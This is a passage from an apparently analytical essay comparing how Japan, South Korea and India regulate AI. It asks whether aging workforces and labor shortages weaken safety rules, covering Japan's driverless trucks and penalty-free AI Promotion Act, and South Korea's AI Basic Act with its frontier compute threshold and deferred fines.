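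South Korea's officials were as eager as Japan's to remove obstacles. Moon promised to "approve first, regulate later." This meant moving from a positive list, under which a product is illegal until a ministry permits it, to a negative list, under which it is legal unless a ministry forbids it. In the meantime, companies could apply to a "regulatory sandbox" for temporary exemptions, such as one granted for a wearable heart monitor. By November 2019 the government had approved 40 information technology projects this way, 30 of which needed lasting changes to laws or rules. Officials argued that outdated laws could delay innovation, and they wanted South Korea to rise from 26th to the top five in a ranking of regulatory environments by 2030.

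Yet the same officials planned a framework law with minimum protections for each new technology, including "kill switches" to shut AI down in an emergency, and they wanted to study whether to back these with criminal penalties. The government included this idea for a binding safety measure in its strategy while it was hurrying to deploy AI, which suggests that haste alone does not lead to weak safety rules.

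National rank was still the main theme five years later. In April 2024, the science ministry launched a high-level council of government and industry to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers (Smart City Korea, 2024). The same announcement included 710 billion won to spread AI in daily life, partly for health and care.

### Kushida's case for demography

Governments justify AI in their official plans, but companies decide which machines to build and buy. In *Japan's Aging Society as a Technological Opportunity*, Kushida (2024) argues that Japanese companies lead and that demography influences their choices through three mechanisms.

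The first is the market for medical devices, transport and help with daily life for older people. In 2019 half of Japan's households had at least one member aged 65 or older, and in 2020 more than a fifth of women in that age group lived alone. The second is the labor shortage, which makes automation worth its cost in jobs that young people avoid. The third is politics. Voters and officials have little reason to resist machines that do work nobody else will do, and the government, which runs large deficits, wants to limit spending on care. Kushida adds that Japan's reluctance to admit immigrants on a large scale increases the pressure.

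Kushida's best evidence comes from construction, where 36% of workers were over 55 in 2022. Cutting a hillside to a precise angle with an excavator used to take up to ten years of experience. In 2014 the equipment maker Komatsu introduced an excavator with sensors that control the cut. The operator places the bucket, watches for rocks and presses a button. Kushida calls this augmentation because a less skilled person does the expert's job, whereas automation removes the person altogether. He expects augmentation to spread sooner because the technology is easier and closer to commercial use.

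The examples show that shortages gave companies a motive, which fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that aging countries adopt more industrial robots. They are weaker evidence that Japan would have developed less of this technology without aging. Komatsu also sells its equipment to countries with younger workforces, where it evidently pays for itself too. Kushida selected cases where technology was spreading and did not compare them with similar industries in a younger country.

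He describes regulation as favorable in some industries but not in others. Construction and mining sites were relatively lightly regulated, which helped Japanese firms and their Silicon Valley partners test driverless machines there. In transport, the law was an obstacle. One stopgap he mentions was raising the maximum age of taxi drivers to 80.

### Truck drivers and driverless trucks

Trucking is a good test of whether a labor shortage can loosen a rule on use. Japanese truck drivers were 48 years old on average in 2020, and many worked very long hours. A labor reform passed in 2018 limited overtime across most of the economy but gave trucking companies until April 2024 to comply. Since then, drivers have been limited to 960 hours of overtime a year, an average of 80 a month, which Japanese authorities associate with death from overwork.

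The government had shortened drivers' hours to protect their health, which contributed to the shortage because the same drivers could carry less. The NX Logistics Research Institute, part of a large Japanese freight group, forecast that without countermeasures trucking capacity would fall 14% short of what was needed in 2024 and 34% short in 2030.

In response, Japan's police raised the highway speed limit for large trucks from 80 to 90 kilometers an hour on the day the cap took effect. The cabinet also decided in 2024 to open truck driving to foreign workers under the visa program that already covered care workers. Parliament placed new obligations on companies that send and receive goods, partly to reduce the hours drivers spend waiting to load.

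Removing the driver from the truck required more fundamental changes, because traffic laws were written for vehicles with human drivers. Engineers grade automation by level. At Level 2, the vehicle steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, it drives itself under set conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. At Level 4, it needs no driver under set conditions, such as on a particular highway in good weather.

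Japan legalized Level 3 automated driving in April 2020 and Level 4 in April 2023. To run a Level 4 vehicle, an operator must submit a plan, get a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and appoint a supervisor, who may work remotely. The first service under the new law began in May 2023 in the rural town of Eiheiji. It carried passengers rather than freight, in small carts along a two-kilometer path at no more than 12 kilometers an hour.

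Parliament passed the Level 4 law in 2022, two years before the overtime cap took effect for trucking. In the 2019 AI strategy, ministers had already scheduled work for fiscal 2020 on the data needed for Level 4 driving on freeways. They listed it under the goal of eliminating accidents caused by human error rather than under the driver shortage. The shortage therefore cannot have been the only reason for the law, though lawmakers knew that the cap was coming and that rural bus services were already losing drivers.

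The shortage's influence is easier to see in later developments. In March 2025 the authorities began reserving a lane at night for self-driving trucks on about 100 kilometers of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, on the main freight route between Tokyo and Nagoya. T2, a Japanese start-up, began hauling freight for paying customers that July with a driver still in the cab, and planned to remove the driver in the fiscal year that starts in April 2027. Driverless trucks were legal in 2026 but, on that schedule, not yet in regular commercial service on highways.

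An intermediate step is a convoy, in which driverless trucks closely follow one with a driver. Kushida notes that this lets one person do the work of three. If drivers in 2030 can carry only 66% of the freight, they would have to spend about 26% of their working time leading three-truck convoys to carry the rest, since 66 × (1 + 2 × 0.26) is roughly 100. That share would be hard to reach because convoys work on long highway stretches, and drivers also spend many hours loading, waiting and making local deliveries.

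The trucking case supports the claim that a labor shortage can speed up changes to rules on AI use, but driverless vehicles are still regulated. Under the 2023 law, a company must have an approved plan and a supervisor in place before a vehicle moves. The permit covers particular vehicles on particular routes and places no duties on developers of general-purpose AI models.

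## 2023 to 2025: Japan passes an AI law without penalties

Japan regulates driverless trucks by vehicle and route, but when it chaired the G7 in 2023, it had no comparable rules for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. Over the next two years, Japanese politicians considered binding duties for those companies, backed by fines, but then passed a law without penalties. The reasons they gave are a first test of whether worry about a shrinking workforce keeps safety rules for frontier AI weak.

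### The Hiroshima AI Process

After their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, the G7 countries began writing shared rules for generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. The *Interim Report (Tentative)* (2024) by the AI Strategic Council and AI Institutional Study Group, two expert panels that advise the Japanese government, describes the talks. That December, the G7 leaders approved guiding principles for everyone who works with AI and a code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced systems. Developers are supposed to identify and reduce risks before and after they release a system.

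Companies follow the code voluntarily. Japan set up a Friends Group to win support beyond the G7, and 55 countries and regions had joined by the end of 2024. The G7 also agreed on a way for developers to report how they apply the code. These efforts gave Japan a leading role in international AI policy and a reason to prefer rules without legal force.

### A proposal with fines

In February 2024, four lawyers and a law professor gave the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) an outline for a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI." They were volunteers from a working group under the party's AI project team, so this was not government policy. Tonomura, Okada and colleagues (2024), in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, proposed that the government designate the developers of AI models above a certain scale. Those developers would have to set up systems for seven tasks:

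- testing models for safety in high-risk areas, with both their own staff and outsiders
- sharing information about risks with other companies and the government
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, from theft
- helping outsiders find and report vulnerabilities
- telling users when they are dealing with generative AI
- publishing what their models can and cannot do
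- researching the risks AI poses to society

The volunteers adapted the list from commitments that American AI companies had made to the White House in 2023. Under their plan, which lawyers call co-regulation, the law would state each duty in general terms and industry would write the detailed standards, such as how often to test a model. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft* (2024) adds that the volunteers did not mean to cover small models or start-ups, or to ban particular models or services.

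Designated developers would report regularly to the government or to a body such as the AI Safety Institute, which Japan founded that month to study how to evaluate AI. The government would publish its assessments and could demand corrections. If a developer broke the rules or had an accident, officials could require documents and inspect its premises. Companies that violated their reporting duties or disobeyed orders would face fines and possibly criminal penalties. The volunteers did not settle the size of the fines or how to measure a model's scale.

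They supported their case that Japan should not be the only major economy without such a law with two scenarios. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima process offers a powerful model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about its training data or security. In the other, a Western developer that has been sharing information voluntarily suffers a serious incident. The developer answers American and European regulators first because they have legal powers, and Japan gets too little information, too late to limit the damage.

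The volunteers worried about what the government would know in an emergency, and neither scenario involves the labor market. They also saw no conflict between binding duties and wider use of AI, since their outline included research subsidies, training and support for AI in government and business.

### Why the government changed course

For a while, binding rules seemed likely. In May 2024 the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team also recommended regulating large general-purpose models, according to Hiroki Habuka's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (CSIS, February 2025). But by August, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida was saying that any new law should be friendly to innovation and business and flexible enough to keep up with the technology (Japan Up Close, 2024). The study group began work that month. In December it published a draft report that favored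 voluntary action and recommended no penalties.

Habuka attributes the change partly to the difficulty of assessing AI risks and the safety of advanced models, and partly to politics in Japan and abroad. The LDP lost its majority in the October 2024 election, which made ambitious laws harder to pass. Donald Trump won the American presidency in November and repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day in office. In Europe, an influential report on competitiveness had raised doubts about the European Union's AI Act, a broad law with large fines.

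The dates support only part of this explanation. Kishida set his conditions before either election. The panels published their draft before Trump took office, so his repeal of the order cannot have shaped the draft, though his promise to repeal it could have.

A shrinking workforce explains the change less well, because Japan's working-age population was falling in February 2024, when the volunteers proposed fines, and still falling in December, when the panels recommended doing without them. The decline may have made ministers more willing to accept a weak law, but it had not stopped people close to the ruling party from proposing a strong one.

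Some people took part in both decisions. Tonomura and the law professor, Naoto Ikegai, were members of the study group, and Okada was a member of the council. Masaaki Taira, who had led the party's AI project team, was now digital minister. No member objected to the draft at the joint meeting on December 26, 2024, according to the panels' minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024).

### The study group's case against penalties

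The study group accepted that penalties make rules easier to enforce, but thought they could hold back the field they apply to. It also thought penalties are slow to adapt, because lawmakers need time to define exactly what to punish. Guidelines can change quickly but depend on companies' willingness to follow them. As a middle way, the group suggested a law that states companies' duties without punishing those who neglect them.

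It also argued that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that new rules might lead them to hold back research or services unnecessarily, which would weaken Japan's competitiveness. It therefore wanted legal restrictions only where companies could not be expected to act on their own. For many risks, such as privacy breaches and unsafe medical devices, it relied on existing laws.

The worry that regulation makes companies overcautious is a reasonable argument against a broad law, but a weaker one against the volunteers' outline. A hospital software firm in Osaka would have had no duties under the outline unless the government set the threshold very low. Most of the companies the outline would have covered are foreign, and the study group noted that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan.

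Another objection applies directly to the outline. Laws elsewhere have identified advanced models by the number of calculations used to train them. The study group pointed out that some newer models perform well with fewer calculations, so such a threshold could miss a dangerous model. Habuka notes that the group reached this view before the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a cheap, powerful model. This is a good reason to choose a different threshold, perhaps based on what a model can do, but it does not explain why the duties should lack penalties.

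The group cited a survey in which 77% of people in Japan said AI needed regulating and only 13% thought current laws made it safe to use. It also listed biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks among the risks, but left security ministries to consider them separately.

The government then invited comments and received more than 4,000 from about 2,000 individuals, mostly about false information and regulation, and 340 from 38 companies and other organizations. The organizations asked the government to keep any surveys and certification from becoming excessive, according to the minutes of the panels' next joint meeting, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). Officials told the panels that they had edited the report without changing its substance, and the panels adopted it on February 4, 2025.

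### What the AI Promotion Act lets the state do

On May 28, 2025, parliament passed a law to promote the development and use of AI, usually called the AI Promotion Act. Most of it took effect on June 4, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要*. The act is a "fundamental law," which in Japan means one that sets basic policy and broad principles, according to the law firm White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*. It has only 28 articles, which create an AI Strategy Headquarters of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister and require the government to adopt a basic plan for AI.

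Three articles matter most to companies. The Cabinet Office's January 2025 briefing on the draft bill explains how officials meant them to work.

Under Article 7, companies that use AI in their business, or offer products and services based on it, must cooperate with government measures, while universities and the public only have to try to. Article 13 tells the state to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. The officials reasoned that norms such as the Hiroshima code do not oblige governments to impose binding rules on their citizens, so non-binding guidelines would be acceptable.

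Article 16 requires the state to gather information, analyze cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and consider countermeasures. The state can then give companies and others guidance, advice and information, and take "other necessary measures." In the briefing, officials gave examples of these seemingly open-ended measures, such as public warnings and reviews of existing rules.

If criminals use a company's voice-cloning service to defraud older people, officials can investigate, ask the company what safeguards it has and advise it to add more. Article 7 requires the company to cooperate, but if it refuses, the Act gives officials no power to fine it, search its offices, order changes or suspend the service. They can ask again, warn the public, or use another law, such as the criminal code, if the company has broken one. The study group wanted foreign companies to have the same obligations,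 and suggested contacting them through their office or representative in Japan if they have one.

Public pressure may sometimes substitute for a penalty. In *Japan's unusual approach to AI policy*, the newsletter Transformer describes a student who made an app that could supposedly identify autism from photographs and had to withdraw it after a public backlash. A company with a reputation in Japan has much more reason to avoid a backlash than a foreign developer with few Japanese customers. Officials would also find it hard to shame a company over a danger that only the company knows about.

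The Act is therefore a binding law that works much like soft law. It does not set special rules for developers of the most capable models or require anyone to test a model before release. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, who had succeeded Kishida, told parliament that the government would start with guidance and take stronger measures if that was not enough. Those measures would need a legal basis, and the Act requires the government to consider new laws if new risks emerge.

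### "The most AI-friendly country in the world"

On December 23, 2025, the cabinet of Ishiba's successor, Sanae Takaichi, adopted the basic plan that the Act required. The Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) set the goal of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world," a slogan Taira's project team had used earlier. The plan gave ministries four tasks: spreading the use of AI, strengthening Japan's ability to develop it, leading on its governance, and adapting industry and employment to it.

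The second theme is "Trustworthy AI." Ministers wanted to reassure a nervous public so that more people would try AI. They also saw trust as a selling point, since Japan had fallen behind in investment but had good data in industry, health care and research. In *Trustworthy AI Is the Goal in the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, Tanabe (2026) of the Daiwa Institute of Research doubts that this advantage is strong, because companies share little data with each other and many small firms have been slow to digitize.

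Early in the plan, the cabinet cited "acute labor shortages across regions" as a reason for Japan to adopt AI ahead of other countries. It put labor shortages first among the problems for which it would support the use of AI, and said local governments were struggling to maintain services as their populations shrank. It also listed population decline, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages among the longstanding problems that AI could help solve.

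AI would affect each of those related problems differently. It cannot reverse population decline, but it can raise each remaining worker's output. It also gives companies something to invest in. Higher productivity could raise wages, but only if employers pass on the gains. In jobs such as nursing-home care, low pay may cause some of the labor shortage. The cabinet's answer is to train "Advanced Essential Workers," people in jobs that society depends on who would earn more by using AI.

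The plan has no numerical target for how many people should use AI. Members of an expert panel had asked for targets for public use and investment, but the government said it was too early, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The most concrete adoption goal is for ministries to give their staff, including those in regional offices, access to generative AI and encourage managers to use it first. Without a target, it will be hard to tell whether the "AI-friendly" policy has worked, though the cabinet promised to choose benchmarks later and revise the plan roughly every year.

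Ministers were more specific about removing obstacles to AI. They ordered a review of existing regulations on the assumption that people will use AI, and planned to loosen consent requirements for personal data that developers use to generate statistics. For companies that develop AI, they relied on guidelines and voluntary efforts.

They also promised to strengthen the AI Safety Institute, which had about 30 staff. The cabinet wanted to roughly double that number immediately. Its example was Britain's AI Security Institute, which had about 200 staff and an initial budget of around £100 million. Takaichi hoped to approach that size, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*, but doubling would bring the Japanese institute to only about 60. More staff would help the government test models that are already public and understand what developers tell it, but would not give it the power to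 demand an unreleased model from a developer that declined to share it.

### What officials said about penalties and labor shortages

The records from December 2024 to December 2025 contain many references to Japan's labor shortage and several arguments against strict regulation, but officials rarely connected the two. The table includes the Cabinet Office's one-page summary of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*.

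| Record | Labor shortage or population decline | Low adoption, investment or competitiveness | Reason given for a light approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study group's draft report, December 2024 | Only a shortage of AI specialists | Low use of generative AI; risk to competitiveness | Penalties may hinder the field and adapt slowly; companies may become overcautious; existing laws cover many risks |
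| Joint meeting of the panels, December 2024 | Ishiba: regions and factories short of workers; Taira: population decline | Ishiba: stronger competitiveness | Yutaka Matsuo, who chaired both panels: avoid excessive regulation that hinders innovation; use existing laws |
| Cabinet Office briefing, January 2025 | One passage, on the uses of AI | Few models, little private investment, low use | International norms do not require binding rules |
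| Cabinet Office summary of the bill, 2025 | None | 12th in the world in private AI investment; 9% of people and 47% of companies use generative AI | None; the Act adds to existing criminal and industry laws |
| AI Basic Plan, December 2025 | Labor shortages; population decline | Lag in use, investment and development | None; relies on voluntary efforts and guidelines |

Ishiba came closest to linking labor shortages to the AI law. At the December 2024 meeting, he described AI as a way to solve social problems and gave the examples of new robots and self-driving vehicles for regions and factories that lacked workers. In the same speech, he told ministers to prepare a bill that would speed up innovation while dealing with risks, but he did not say that penalties would prevent factories from using robots. At the January briefing, officials cited labor shortages as a reason for the public to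 take an interest in AI, and gave care robots and automated farming as examples.

Low adoption was a far more common concern. According to the briefing, officials thought many people avoided AI because they feared its risks. In one 2024 survey, about 80% of people who had used AI were more hopeful than worried about its spread, while about 70% of those who had not were more worried than hopeful. The difference may arise because hopeful people are more likely to try AI. Still, officials concluded that the government had to reduce public anxiety to increase use, and they presented transparency measures as a way to do so. By that reasoning, safety rules can encourage people to adopt AI, whereas the claim about demography assumes that officials see such rules mainly as a source of delay.

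In a resolution on the AI bill, the upper house of parliament asked the government to both minimize risk and weigh the benefits of wider AI use when writing its guidelines. The resolution also called for research into AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in accordance with human values and goals.

The claim is weaker because officials argued that Japan was behind its rivals, not that it was too short of workers to risk penalizing AI developers. In 2023, private investors put about $0.7 billion into AI in Japan, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States. A country that wants to close such a gap has reason to regulate AI companies lightly, whatever the age of its population. Aging may have added to the urgency without anyone saying so, but the labor shortage became most prominent in the plan of December 2025, seven months after parliament passed the Act.

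## December 2024 to January 2026: South Korea's AI law covers frontier models but defers fines

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, the same day Japan's expert panels raised no objection to a law without penalties. The Korean law, which took effect on January 22, 2026, includes penalties and, unlike Japan's, requires developers of the largest models to manage those models' risks. But the government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year, and it set the criteria for the largest models so high that in January 2026 officials believed no model in the world met them.

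Lawmakers combined 19 bills into the Act, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). Five came from the party then in government, 12 from the opposition and two from both. The opposition took power in June 2025 and kept the planned start date. The Act's purposes are to protect human rights and dignity, improve the quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness, according to Article 1 in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

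### Mostly a law to promote AI

Lawmakers say that 80–90% of the Act promotes the industry, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a Stimson Center analysis. The science ministry must write a master plan every three years, and the AI Action Plan is the one for 2026 to 2028. The state must support research, training data, data centers, start-ups and companies that adopt AI. The Act also places a national AI committee under the president and gives a legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, which the government had opened a month before the vote.

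The Assembly first amended the Act on December 30, 2025, before it took effect, again mainly to promote AI. Since July 2026 the ministry has been able to confirm AI products that public buyers should consider first, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

### Who has duties

The rest of the Act regulates businesses that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that a company does not become an "AI business operator" just because its staff use a chatbot to summarize internal documents. Much of the AI that employers adopt to manage with fewer people is internal in this way, so the Act may barely affect it. Large companies are less sure whether the Act covers systems they build and share with affiliates. In October 2026 their lobby, the Federation of Korean Industries, asked the ministry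 to treat ordinary internal AI separately, as Jo Min-gyo reports in *한경협 "사내 업무용 AI 규제 명확히 해야"…19개 개선 건의*.

The law sets duties for three groups of AI. The table draws on CSET's translation, the law firm Cooley's summary of the duties, and the description of the frontier criteria in the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

| Group | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
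| High-impact AI | Systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in ten areas, including energy, health care, medical devices, hiring, loans, transport and student assessment | Check before launch whether the system qualifies; explain its results; protect users; let people supervise it; keep records |
| Generative AI | AI that produces text, images, sound or video | Tell users in advance; label what the AI produces, clearly if it could pass for real |
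| High-performance AI | Systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet two other conditions | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life; report the results to the ministry |

The first two groups mostly face rules on use, and the third faces a frontier safety rule. At a January 2026 briefing, officials described high-impact AI as fully automated systems and said no service in South Korea qualified yet, though self-driving vehicles at Level 4 or above might, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. On that reading, the duties don't apply to a program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor, but may apply to one that acts without a doctor.

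The duties, which include providing for human supervision, therefore apply to the uses of AI that save the most labor. Lawmakers also put health care and transport on the list, though they could have spared these fields, where aging countries particularly want automation. The ministry's narrow reading may not last, because the definition in the Act does not mention full automation. Lee Kwang-wook advises companies to look closely at AI that strongly influences decisions about loans, jobs or medical treatment, even if it does not fully automate them.

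### The threshold for the largest models

The frontier rule depends first on training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. The threshold is a running total of 10^26 FLOPs, a unit easily confused with the measure of a computer's speed. A chip that sustains a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, while a cluster of 20,000 such chips would take about two months.

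Under the presidential decree that fills in the law's details, the system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad or critical harm to basic rights. A system must meet all three conditions, according to Yun (2026) in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*.

The extra conditions have no numerical thresholds, so the ministry and developers could disagree about whether a model meets them. A model could also stop meeting the technology condition as it ages, which would release its developer from the duties. A system trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 might no longer be state of the art in 2028, though it would be just as capable of helping someone carry out a cyberattack.

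A developer that meets the criteria must identify the serious harms its system could cause, assess how likely and severe they are, reduce them, and keep monitoring after release. The developer must then report these steps to the science ministry, which has published guidelines on how to meet these duties.

Officials called the rule a world first. The European Union, a bloc rather than a single country, had already applied duties to developers of general-purpose models in August 2025. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the South Korean threshold.

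When the Act took effect, the ministry believed that no existing model, in South Korea or abroad, met its criteria. Later, the threshold could still miss capable models if developers find ways to train them with fewer calculations. Japan's study group had raised this objection in 2024.

If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a capability that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 10^26 in 2026 and 5 × 10^25 in 2027. By then, a developer could reach it without any duty to assess its risks.

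On August 3, 2026, Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and nine other lawmakers introduced a bill that would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, as Ahn Se-jun (2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The bill would cover a dangerous model however little compute its developer had used, but officials would need testing to recognize the danger. In June, Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party introduced a bill on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Companies would have to set limits on an agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

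### Small fines and a year without them

The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, and can suspend a service that threatens safety. Fines go up to 30 million won, about $20,000. According to Cooley, companies can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a required representative in South Korea, disobeying an order or refusing an inspection. The Korea Herald reports that only companies that ignore an order can be fined. On either account, a developer that skipped its frontier risk plan could be fined for this only if it then disobeyed a ministry order to comply.

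The maximum fine equals about 16 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in 1 trillion won a year. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million for the worst violations. Suspending a service is a much stronger threat, at least to a developer with many South Korean customers.

The Act also makes foreign companies easier to reach. A developer without an office in the country must appoint a representative if it had revenue of at least 1 trillion won the previous year, earned 10 billion won from AI services, or averaged a million daily users in South Korea. Officials expect this to cover only a handful of companies, such as Google and OpenAI, according to *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026). The representative at least gives South Korean officials someone to ask about a foreign model, whereas the volunteers who proposed fines in Japan had worried about a foreign developer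 whose model the government knew nothing about.

The duties have applied since January 22, 2026, but the ministry has suspended investigations, corrective orders and fines for at least a year, according to Shin & Kim. It kept an exception for cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. Officials could still investigate and impose a fine if an AI system killed someone, but they would probably offer advice if a developer failed to file a report.

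Companies had asked for more than a deferral of fines, and one lawmaker proposed delaying the Act until January 2029. Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry refused in December 2025 to suspend the duties themselves. As a result, the ministry can start enforcing the Act by ending its deferral of fines, without asking the Assembly.

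The grace period could end as early as January 22, 2027. As of early December 2026, the ministry did not appear to have announced whether it would extend it. Officials had said the decision would depend on international standards and market conditions, and the EU has since postponed its rules for many high-risk systems to December 2027, which strengthens the case for waiting. The ministry also considers its guidelines on high-impact AI too vague and is rewriting them. *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (Seoul Shinmun, 2026) reports that the ministry aims to finish in January 2027 and promises to publish the new guidelines by the middle of the year at the latest. Any fines before then would be based on the current guidelines.

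### Amendments since the Act took effect

The latest amendment to clear the cabinet, on October 13, 2026, requires organizations that build AI training data in government projects to share it on a public platform from April 2027, with exceptions for trade secrets, privacy and national security (Newspim, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과*, 2026). The amendment adds no duties for frontier developers.

Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend the Act between June 22 and August 3, 2026, including Kim Sung-won's. In November, the presidential AI committee told ministries to consider amending the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones. Defense, which the Act does not cover, would get separate legislation. The committee also adopted a principle of acting immediately when there is a confirmed danger to life, safety or basic rights and a clear gap in the law.

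The committee counted 477 bills mentioning AI since the current Assembly convened in 2024, according to *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련* (OhmyNews, 2026). It classed 157 as promoting AI or its adoption, 102 as preventing misuse, and only 15 as about AI safety and trust. Lawmakers have been more willing to regulate people who misuse AI than the companies that develop it.

### Too strict or too weak?

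The American think tank ITIF, which usually favors light regulation of technology, approves of the Act's support for data, industrial clusters and adoption. But its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) argues that the regulatory part "falls dangerously short." It objects to definitions broad enough to cover ordinary tools, to labeling rules and compute thresholds, and to requirements that companies document their procedures instead of measuring how their systems perform.

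Experience in 2026 supports the complaint about labels better than the one about burdens from the compute threshold. No known model met the threshold, so it burdened developers very little. But of the 461 online questions that companies had sent to the ministry's help desk by late September, 212 were about transparency and 117 were about whether a system was high-impact, according to Jo Byeo-ri (2026), *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. The guidelines let a company mark AI output with data that only machines can read, but the company must then also tell people in words at least once, so the hidden mark saves it little trouble. A bill in committee would have developers add machine-readable marks and service companies add visible ones.

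Small companies were also unprepared. In a December 2025 survey of 101 AI start-ups, 98% had no system for complying with the Act and nearly half did not know its details well (Mok, 2026, *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*). The Startup Alliance, which ran the survey, has an interest in the result, but the number of questions to the help desk suggests the confusion was real.

Civil society groups complain of the opposite, that the Act's thresholds are ineffective and companies that ignore it face almost no consequences. South Korea's human rights commission also warned that the decree's vagueness would probably create loopholes. Lee illustrates the gap with Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, which in January 2026 let people turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. Under the Act, xAI would owe at most 30 million won for leaving off a label, and the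 person in the photograph would get nothing. Other laws fill part of the gap, since making such images in order to distribute them can bring five years in prison, but they punish the person who made the image.

Responsibility is harder to assign when AI causes harm by acting on its own. At an event in Seoul in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said that the Act leaves unclear who must manage which AI, and lacks procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims after such harm, according to Kim Dong-won (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. Lee would end the grace period in stages and raise the fines. This would address the groups' complaint about consequences, but would achieve little for frontier models unless the threshold also changed.

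### Reasons for "minimum regulation"

The ministry calls its approach "minimum regulation." Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters in January 2026 that the goal was to let people use AI with a sense of trust and not to stop its development. Japanese officials had similarly argued that reassuring the public would increase use. When the ministry published its draft decree in September 2025, it said it wanted to put promotion first, reduce uncertainty and compliance costs, and balance global trends with the state of South Korea's AI industry, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*.

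Competition with other countries is the most prominent reason. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon, a former head of AI research at LG, presented the Act as a foundation for making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to pace their work so that safety checks could keep up, Bae replied that South Korea was in no position to slow down. He wanted responsibility to accompany speed and argued that safeguards would let research and industry go faster, which is a case for some regulation as well as for limiting it.

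Companies gave practical reasons. Start-ups resented being first, and the Federation of Korean Industries wanted each company's duties to match its role. CCIA (2025), an American technology lobby group, also asked the ministry to separate developers' duties from those of businesses that build services on their models. None of these reasons depends on the size of South Korea's workforce.

Aging and labor shortages are not among the purposes in Article 1 or the reasons that the ministry and these industry groups gave for regulating AI companies lightly, though lawmakers may have raised them in debate. The shrinking workforce might have come up in the 2026 decree on groups that have trouble using AI, but officials named jobseekers, women returning to work after a career break, farmers and employees of small companies outside the Seoul region. Most of these people need work or better tools, and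 the decree offers them help with access to AI.

Demography could still matter indirectly, because the AI Action Plan begins with the need to return the economy to growth, and a working-age population that shrinks by 1% a year makes that harder. But the amendment that deals most directly with employment would tighten the law by extending its high-impact category to AI that strongly influences how employers assign, schedule and manage workers. Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party and ten other lawmakers proposed it, partly because they see such AI as a threat to job security.

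## 2025 and 2026: India plans AI around jobs for a young workforce

In South Korea, eleven lawmakers proposed adding job security to an existing AI law. Indian government economists were working out how to pace AI to protect employment before ministers had decided that India needed an AI law.

### Nearly eight million jobs a year

India's finance ministry has estimated that the country needs about 7.85 million new jobs outside farming every year until 2030. That would cover young people starting work and people leaving agriculture, which still employed about 46% of workers in the year to June 2024. A country with a high share of working-age people can grow faster for a few decades if those people find work. Economists call this gain the demographic dividend.

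Official unemployment that year was 3.2% overall and 10.2% among people aged 15 to 29. The overall rate is low partly because few Indians can afford to be out of work. About 58% of workers are self-employed, a category that includes unpaid helpers on family farms and in family shops. The International Labour Organization estimates that nearly 90% of workers have informal jobs, usually without a written contract or social insurance. It also found that 29% of young graduates were unemployed in 2022, compared with 3% of young people who could not read or write. Graduates can often live with their families while they wait for office jobs, which are the jobs most exposed to AI.

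### Exposed office jobs

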